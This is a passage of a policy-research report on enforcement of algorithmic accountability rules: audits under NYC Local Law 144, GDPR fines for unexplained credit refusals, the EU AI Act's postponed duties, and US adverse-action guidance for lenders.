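The law, Local Law 144, covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or classify people for jobs or promotions. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, where people can also report employers that broke the rules.

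The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

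Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job advertisement, so the cost of a breach is unclear. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. The companies that build and lease out the software have no duties under the law, even though they often hold the data an auditor needs.

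### A search of 391 employers

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

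The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The study cannot show how many of the 95 per cent of employers for which it found no report broke the law. An employer without a report may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have completed an audit and either kept it private or posted it where nobody could find it. Similarly, an employer with no visible notice may have emailed one to applicants, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law because they cannot tell whether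 the law applies to it.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law without publishing anything. Similarly, some managers in the 2019 experiment responded to news of regulation by planning to use less AI.

Some employers have a strong reason to keep an audit private, because a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below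 the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not prove that it was the cause.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one.

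These audits look less favourable than the earlier ones, since 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit can report dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. The later collection was also larger.

Readers often cannot tell whether a published ratio describes the employer that posted it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results in reports posted by different companies. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results cannot show how the tool treats real people.

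Missing data is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest selection rates that were possible for each group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

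s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower one assumes they all failed, and the higher one that they all advanced. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, the ratio for women is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45 in 150 to 95 in 150. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

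By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to have all come from one group. When the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

Gerchick and colleagues also found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of them, although the law forbids using a tool more than a year after its last audit. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or published a new report after the search ended. Still, if employers had only needed time to learn about the law, more of them should have published in the second year.

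### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review (report 2024-N-6) called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

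The 17 include problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They report that the department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so it was checking employers that had made some effort to comply. The comparison shows how much the department missed in documents it had read, but not how many employers had published nothing.

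For those employers, the department waited for complaints and received only two over the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. One reason may be that complaints got lost. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools never reached the department. Staff on the line told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they do not know that software rejected them.

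Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did. The department had also made little use of its own procedures for reviewing audits or of the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

The department's commissioner at the time had already explained part of the reason. In June 2025, she told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department would take "an education-first approach" and had not received many complaints. It later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it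 relied on complaints and missed most of the test calls.

### What the city has done since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, yearly checks that audits are up to date, and more use of outside technical advice. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, and it did not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

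A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in January 2026 with a larger budget and a reputation for aggressive enforcement from his time at the Federal Trade Commission. He told the council in May that the department had 409 staff and could employ up to 561, its highest limit ever (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and a car dealer, among others, but none under Local Law 144.

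In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of the law as quiet. The department proposed a new AI rule in October, but it would give customers the option of speaking to a person and does not concern hiring (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, citing the department's new research division and its wider record. Employers may therefore now expect enforcement, even though no prominent case has tested the law.

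No count of employers' audits appears to cover 2026, so it is unclear whether this change in expectations has led more employers to publish them. City agencies, which report their algorithms under a separate law, documented a record number of tools in March 2026. But a state audit found that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026), so the record could mean that agencies reported more fully or that they used more AI.

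Not all lawmakers have copied New York City's approach. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to notify people about automated tools but does not require audits. Cunningham and Witt note that an earlier version would have made employers disclose the main reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature removed this explainability requirement.

### What breaking the law costs

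A rough sum shows why an employer might ignore Local Law 144. An employer that cares only about money will pay for an audit if the audit costs less than the expected fine:

chance of a fine in a year × daily penalty × days in breach

The sum needs several assumptions:

- An audit costs $20,000 a year. This is an invented round figure.
- The city counts one violation a day for a full year. The fine is then $182,500 at the lowest daily rate and $547,500 at the highest, which Wright and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum.
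- 1,000 employers are breaking the law. This figure is also invented, because nobody knows the real one.
- The city receives one complaint a year, in line with the reported two complaints in two years. Each complaint names a different guilty employer and leads to a full fine. This is generous to the city, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote.

The chance of a fine is then one in 1,000. The table also shows what happens under more favourable assumptions.

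| Assumption | Chance of a fine in a year | Expected fine at $500 a day | Expected fine at $1,500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint a year, 1,000 employers in breach | 0.1% | $183 | $548 |
| Four complaints a year, 1,000 employers in breach | 0.4% | $730 | $2,190 |
| One complaint a year, 100 employers in breach | 1% | $1,825 | $5,475 |
| City reviews every employer and catches one violation in 17 | 5.9% | $10,735 | $32,206 |

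In the first three rows, the audit costs far more than the expected fine. The second row is roughly what would happen if 75 per cent of real complaints had been getting lost and the city fixed the problem, so better call handling alone would not make the audit worthwhile. The chance of a fine would have to reach 3.7 per cent at the highest daily rate, or 11 per cent at the lowest, to justify a $20,000 audit.

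Compliance is the better choice only in the last row, which uses the highest rate. That row applies the department's record on the 32 companies to every employer. This is unrealistic for an employer that has published nothing, because the department drew its list from companies that had published something. Publishing an audit could therefore increase an employer's chance of being checked, similar to the regulatory opportunism in Lambin and Raizonville's model.

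The definition of "violation" could change the result greatly. If the city counted each applicant as a separate violation, an employer with 110 applicants a day would face an expected fine of about $20,000, even with a 0.1 per cent chance of being fined and at the lowest rate. A court ruling or a clear statement from the department on this point might deter large employers as much as a team of new inspectors would.

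The calculation also leaves out factors that make compliance more or less likely. A published audit may help someone sue for discrimination, so compliance can cost more than the auditor's fee. But an audit is cheaper if the vendor arranges one for all its customers, and some companies obey laws without calculating the odds of being caught. At least a few dozen organisations published audits when the expected fine was close to nothing, so fear of city enforcement cannot have been their main reason.

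### Two cases where expectations rose

New York City's rule stayed the same throughout these studies. In two other cases, authorities began to expect more disclosure, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a template for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. They publish the completed records on a central register, whereas New York City has no central register for employers' audits. Using the template was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that the register held nine records and that no Whitehall department had added one since the announcement. By January 2025 it held 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government*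 (2025), which considered this slow progress.

The mandate produced almost no records in its first nine months, and the number then more than tripled in about two months. Part of the delay may have been the time departments needed to write and approve their records. But a new government had also taken office in July 2024, the press had drawn attention to the empty register, and in December officials published a policy on which algorithms the mandate covered. The mandate is government policy and carries no fine, so embarrassment and clearer instructions are more likely explanations for the late rise than fear of punishment.

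The second case concerns medical devices that use AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the model's training data and measured accuracy. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance.

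In October 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles of good practice for machine learning in medical devices, which included giving users clear information. Devices cleared afterwards scored 0.88 points higher on average, but the study had no comparison group unaffected by the principles. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because the number and variety of AI devices were growing quickly and reviewers were gaining experience with them. Even if the principles caused all of it, the typical manufacturer still left out most of the 17 items, and the FDA still cleared its device.

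## European fines for missing explanations and the postponed duties of the AI Act

New York City's consumer department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years and apparently fined nobody. The Berlin authority imposed a €300,000 fine after one complaint from a customer whose credit card application had been rejected. It was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people ask how a machine reached a decision about them. The relevant duties concern explainability rather than interpretability.

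### What the GDPR requires

A firm that makes automated decisions must tell people so when it collects their data, whether from them (Article 13) or from someone else (Article 14). It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the processing and its likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to ask for the same information later, which matters most in practice because people tend to ask after a refusal.

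Under Article 22, a firm may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone unless a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human review, express their view and contest the decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed (Górski, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, 2026).

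It was also unclear whether the rules on automated decisions covered credit agencies, since an agency produces a score and the lender makes the decision. On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On the same day, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2023), argued that the reasoning extends to many AI systems if they play a decisive part in the outcome, such as one that selects suitable patients for a medical study.

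A company that supplies scores can therefore owe an explanation to people who have never been its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer could do less because the rule applied only to the firm that bought from it. The Schufa ruling makes it harder for companies that supply credit scores to do the same.

### The Berlin fine

The Berlin bank's online form asked applicants for personal details, income and occupation. Its system combined the answers with data from outside sources and rejected one customer without giving a particular reason. The customer, who had a good Schufa score and a high regular income, asked the bank to explain. According to BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of the Berlin data protection authority, the bank made general statements about its scoring procedure but refused to say why it considered this customer a poor risk.

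BlnBDI found that the customer could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to the case. The bank should have disclosed the data behind the decision, the factors that decided it and the criteria for rejection as they applied to this customer. BlnBDI does not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a public database of GDPR fines, identifies it as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

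The bank probably could have explained the rejection. *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, an English summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), reports that the algorithm relied on criteria and rules the bank had defined beforehand. If so, staff could have looked up which ones the customer had failed. The bank needed a better process for answering customers, and may not have needed SHAP or a more readable model.

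In setting the fine, BlnBDI considered the bank's high turnover and that it had deliberately designed its application and information processes this way. It reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach, had already changed its processes and promised further improvements. The bank accepted the fine. BlnBDI does not describe the changes, which could range from a new letter template to a new scoring system.

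### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information firm, had rated her credit standing as too low. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) reports that when she asked the firm about her score, it gave her one that indicated excellent creditworthiness. She wanted to know how the firm had arrived at the score it must have sent to the operator, but it refused to give further details, calling them trade secrets.

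An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR because it neither provided meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately justified why it could not. A second court, in Vienna, had to enforce that decision and needed to know exactly what the firm must hand over. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court thought this should include the data used to build each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value assigned to the customer for each factor. The court's technical expert also wanted a list of other people the firm had scored by the same rules.

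The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that a firm might instead show how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

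Trade secrecy no longer justifies a blanket refusal. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret.

The Court of Justice could not impose a fine, because in cases of this kind it only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. The Court's press release does not report what Dun & Bradstreet did afterwards.

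The Austrian data protection authority reacted to the judgment within two weeks. In a letter of 11 March 2025 to the trade association for financial service providers, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably no longer be enough and that answers must address the individual case. It said it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine firms that failed to comply. It also offered to discuss a code of conduct for the industry. The letter is good evidence that the authority's expectations rose, but it does not show whether firms met them.

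### The Hamburg fine

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an automated system had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The announcement does not specify what the company's answers left out.

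HmbBfDI reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and made substantial efforts, during both the investigation and the penalty proceedings, to improve how it handled such requests. The company accepted the fine.

In both German cases, the firm improved its processes before the authority had set the fine. This suggests that an investigation can itself change a firm's behaviour, although each firm also knew that improvements might reduce the fine. The prospect of a smaller fine could also weaken the incentive to act early, because a firm that expects credit for improving after a complaint has some reason to wait for one.

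The authorities describe changes to how the firms dealt with customers. They do not say whether either firm spent more on explanation methods, hired specialists or replaced its model, so the two cases are evidence about how firms answer requests and only indirectly about whether they invest in explainability.

### How rare these fines are

The Hamburg fine ranks 253rd by size among the 3,059 GDPR fines recorded by Enforcement Tracker (*ETid 2892*), and the Berlin fine ranked 301st of 3,050. Both are among the largest tenth, but together they make up fewer than one in 1,500 of the recorded fines.

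Fines for missing explanations are hard to count because the database puts even these two in different categories. It lists the Berlin case under data subjects' rights and the Hamburg case under general principles of data processing. There may also be borderline cases. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht Dezember 2025* (2025) calls a €2.7 million fine on a financial company comparable, and links to the Dutch authority's notice about Experian, another credit information firm.

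Other fines that look relevant were not for missing explanations. Poland's authority, for example, fined Toyota Bank Polska a total of €132,000 in a case that involved credit profiling. The decision, as summarised by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was partly about leaving the profiling out of the bank's records and failing to assess its risks, and did not concern explaining a refusal to a customer.

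These fines were large for the authorities that imposed them. *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), a BlnBDI press release, puts the authority's 2023 fines on private organisations at €549,410, so the bank paid more than half. The Hamburg company paid nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 its authority imposed in the first nine months of 2025. But both fines were far below the GDPR's maximum for such breaches, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

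A low number of fines does not show how many firms break the rule, because a case like the one in Berlin requires a refused customer to ask for reasons, recognise that the answer is inadequate and complain.

### Whether a lawful explanation requires insight into the model

A firm can satisfy much of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment without understanding how its model works inside. It can find out how different data would have changed a score by altering the inputs and running the model again. This works as well for boosted trees or a neural network as for a scorecard. Listing the personal data the system used requires good records rather than interpretability.

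"Actually applied" is a harder condition to meet. A lender with a scorecard can meet it by reading off the points, but one with an opaque model depends on an explanation layer that may not match what the model did. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that SHAP is sensitive to how a model treats unrealistic combinations of inputs, and that someone who wants to mislead can manipulate it. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation with information such as how stable the explanation is. To be sure its explanations described the principles actually applied, a lender would need to make some checks of this kind.

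European courts used to accept less detailed explanations. Górski reports that the Amsterdam appeal court ruled in 2023 that a firm need only disclose how much weight its system gives each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. A customer could learn from this that income generally counts for half the score, but not that an old missed payment decided their application. In its 2025 letter, the Austrian authority ruled out explanations this general.

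The law now gives firms a stronger reason to be able to explain individual decisions, but they can still choose how. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, and that they value readability mainly because it helps their own staff improve the model. A bank with such a model already has most of what it needs to answer a customer, but it still has to turn a table of points into an explanation the customer can follow.

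### Explanations that cannot show a decision was wrong

The customers in Berlin and Hamburg thought their refusals were mistaken. Enforcement Tracker describes the Hamburg applications as "incorrectly declined", but HmbBfDI's announcement says only that the customers had good credit standing. HmbBfDI fined the company for its poor answers. An authority can fully enforce the right to an explanation without finding out whether the refusal was right.

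Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods cannot settle that question either. They distinguish recourse, in which applicants accept the decision and learn what to change, from contestability, in which applicants try to show that the decision was wrong. An explanation that is useful for recourse may be almost worthless for contesting the decision.

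They define a wrong decision by the lender's own standard. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 per cent. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true data imply a chance above 90 per cent, but the lender's model estimated it badly or used false data. The refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid when the lender decides, so most disputes have to be about the first kind of error.

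Suppose the model gives an applicant who earns £30,000 an 89 per cent chance of repaying. A counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved the same person on £30,200. The applicant may object that such a small difference should not matter. If that is correct, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the wrong decision may be the approval at £30,200, in which case the applicant has found an error and still has no claim to the loan.

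Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for a set of facts that almost guarantees the same decision for similar people. The table shows what follows when an explanation conflicts with an applicant's expectation, assuming the expectation is correct and some technical conditions hold.

| Method | Example of a correct expectation | What the conflict proves |
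|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby, perhaps about somebody else |
| LIME | A higher income never makes repayment less likely | A wrong estimate somewhere nearby, perhaps too small to change any decision |
| Anchors | A certain salary and job history are enough for approval | A wrong decision somewhere nearby, perhaps about somebody else |

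Almost every model makes some errors, so none of these conflicts requires a lender to reverse a particular refusal. If the expectation is mistaken, the conflict is not evidence of an error in the model.

The proofs do not cover SHAP, one of the most popular methods among British financial firms. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a variant in a footnote and consider it even less reliable for this purpose. They also expect their conclusion to hold for mechanistic interpretability, but have not shown this.

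*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more broadly that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, so such methods cannot let people genuinely contest a decision. That conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered case and confirm that the decision changes.

A true counterfactual can still mislead through what it omits. Suppose a refused applicant would have succeeded with either £3,000 more income or a different postcode. A lender that mentions only the income tells the truth but hides the role of the postcode, which is the fact most likely to cause trouble. Langenbucher and Bauer warn of such selective explanations, which an applicant without access to the model could hardly detect. They propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, examine the model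 and produce standardised explanations. This would also reduce strategic opacity, because the firm would no longer control what outsiders could find out.

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give customers. Firms can give people weights and formulas they cannot use, which creates what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction" of formal compliance without real effect. Górski's alternative is a justification like the one a judge writes, which sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument connecting them to the result, without describing the brain activity behind the decision.

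The comparison with judges also shows a weakness in the proposal. As Górski acknowledges, the reasons a judge gives may differ from what led to the decision. A bank could write a persuasive justification that cites a factor its model never used. This would be easier to read than a list of SHAP values but would not describe the principles actually applied. A good justification has to start from an accurate account of what the system did, so the bank would still have to do the technical work.

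The defence of the existing law is that an explanation only has to give the customer enough to begin a challenge, not prove an error. The GDPR requires an explanation of the principles actually applied so that people can understand a decision and challenge it. The challenge then goes to a human reviewer, who can investigate further.

This defence is fairly strong for one common type of mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision, and the first is false data. For example, a lender may have attached another person's court judgment to an applicant with the same name. An applicant who learns which data the lender used, as the Court of Justice requires, may spot the error without any insight into the model. The applicant would then need to know whether the correct data would have changed the result, so the researchers recommend letting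 people test a limited number of alternative inputs.

The second kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of using AI to cheat might produce dated drafts of an essay. People could submit such evidence under Article 22, which already gives them the right to express their point of view, but somebody still has to consider it.

The law helps least with the third kind, disagreement among equally good models. Many credit models can have about the same error rate, as Rudin argues, yet they may disagree about a particular person. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 40 per cent chance of getting this case wrong. An applicant who knew this would have a good argument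 for a second look, but an explanation of the chosen model alone would not reveal the disagreement.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. They admit that training many models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that letting people query a model might expose company secrets. Their interpretation is ambitious for the third kind. It relies partly on the preamble's call for statistical procedures that minimise errors, and the Court's press release on Dun & Bradstreet does not mention a duty to disclose how other models would have decided.

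### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to explain. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

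Neither article specifies which explanation method a company should use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's wording into technical properties, such as how faithful an explanation is to the model and how well it withstands small changes. It then ranks methods by their potential for compliance. A legal expert on the team helped judge whether the Act requires each property, treats it as desirable or leaves it unspecified. A company that follows such a ranking relies on the researchers' reading of the law, which no court has tested.

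Article 86 applies only to uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and it excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

Górski concludes that this last condition excludes consumer credit scoring, one of the most obvious uses of Article 86, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation. The directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR because it requires only that the assessment involve automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Its provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *The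 Hollow Explanation* (2026).

The AI Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, are for prohibited practices. A provider that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. In both cases the limit is the higher figure, or the lower one for small firms. The list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum does not include Article 86, so member states set the penalty for refusing someone an explanation.

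The Act could also make inspection more effective because, as Górski notes, it allows market surveillance authorities to obtain a system's source code. An authority with that power and the staff to use it would depend less on the explanations a firm chose to give.

### The postponement and what firms did next

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

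No published study appears to have measured whether firms slowed down, kept up or brought forward their work on explainability after the postponement. The worldwide survey of financial firms closed in January 2026, too early to detect a change. The experts who predicted superficial compliance with the Act gave their interviews even earlier, while the original deadline still applied.

Law firms have published advice, but it is a poor substitute for evidence of what companies did. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes both the GDPR and the AI Act as crucial for anyone who uses AI to make decisions. It appeared before the amendment, and the firm has legal services to sell.

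The postponement could slow investment. Górski argues that organisations have much less motivation to introduce rules on explanation when the law does not require them, and cites a survey about AI tools for legal work in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation. A firm with a fixed budget could also use the extra 16 months to wait for clearer technical standards. But a company that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for much of the work and would save little by abandoning it six days before the deadline.

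The effect of the delay probably differs between industries. It changes little about what a lender must tell a refused applicant, because the GDPR and now the Consumer Credit Directive still apply. An employer whose recruiters make a real choice after seeing an AI system's ranking may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which would make the AI Act its main reason to invest. If the delay reduces spending on explainability, the drop should appear first among such employers and their vendors.

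## North American lenders under rules that were tightened and relaxed

The EU postponed duties that had not yet begun, whereas US regulators have withdrawn or softened guidance that lenders had already worked under, in some cases for 15 years. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, because a statute requires it. But regulators will no longer criticise banks for departing from their guidance on testing and understanding models. Canada's banking supervisor, by contrast, is raising its expectations of lenders.

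### Specific reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Its 1976 amendments also require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or reduce a credit limit. The idea was that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants who knew the reasons could correct mistakes or improve their finances.

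Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific, as well as limited to factors the lender actually used. A lender may not simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must include it in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

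A lender that uses boosted trees needs both an explanation layer and staff to meet this duty. The staff must turn hundreds of inputs into reasons an applicant can recognise, check that those reasons reflect what the model did, and justify the choice of comparison group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (May 2022), it warned lenders not to use a model that prevents them from giving accurate reasons. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own methods as a defence. In a footnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations that lenders must be able to validate, and added that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. On this reading, a lender could break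 the law by choosing an opaque model even if it had bought a respected explanation tool.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (September 2023) dealt with the wording of notices. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest item when the true reason is missing. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably too vague. So is "purchasing history" when a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission had already alleged that the lender CompuCredit limited customers' credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

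Circulars give policy guidance to the authorities that enforce the law, including state attorneys general, but impose no legal requirements of their own. Still, these circulars clarified what Regulation B means for opaque models and gave lenders reason to expect that someone would check their compliance.

### Withdrawn circulars and an unchanged statute

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a US government summary. The CFPB's formal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the documents' analysis. The CFPB had adopted a general policy of not issuing guidance.

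The statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations stayed in force, so a lender that gives false reasons still breaks the law. The example of the car's age comes from those interpretations, so it still applies. But the warning about validating post-hoc explanations came from the 2022 circular, so a lender's lawyers now have more room to argue about how much checking is enough.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The most important removes liability under the Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision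 and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

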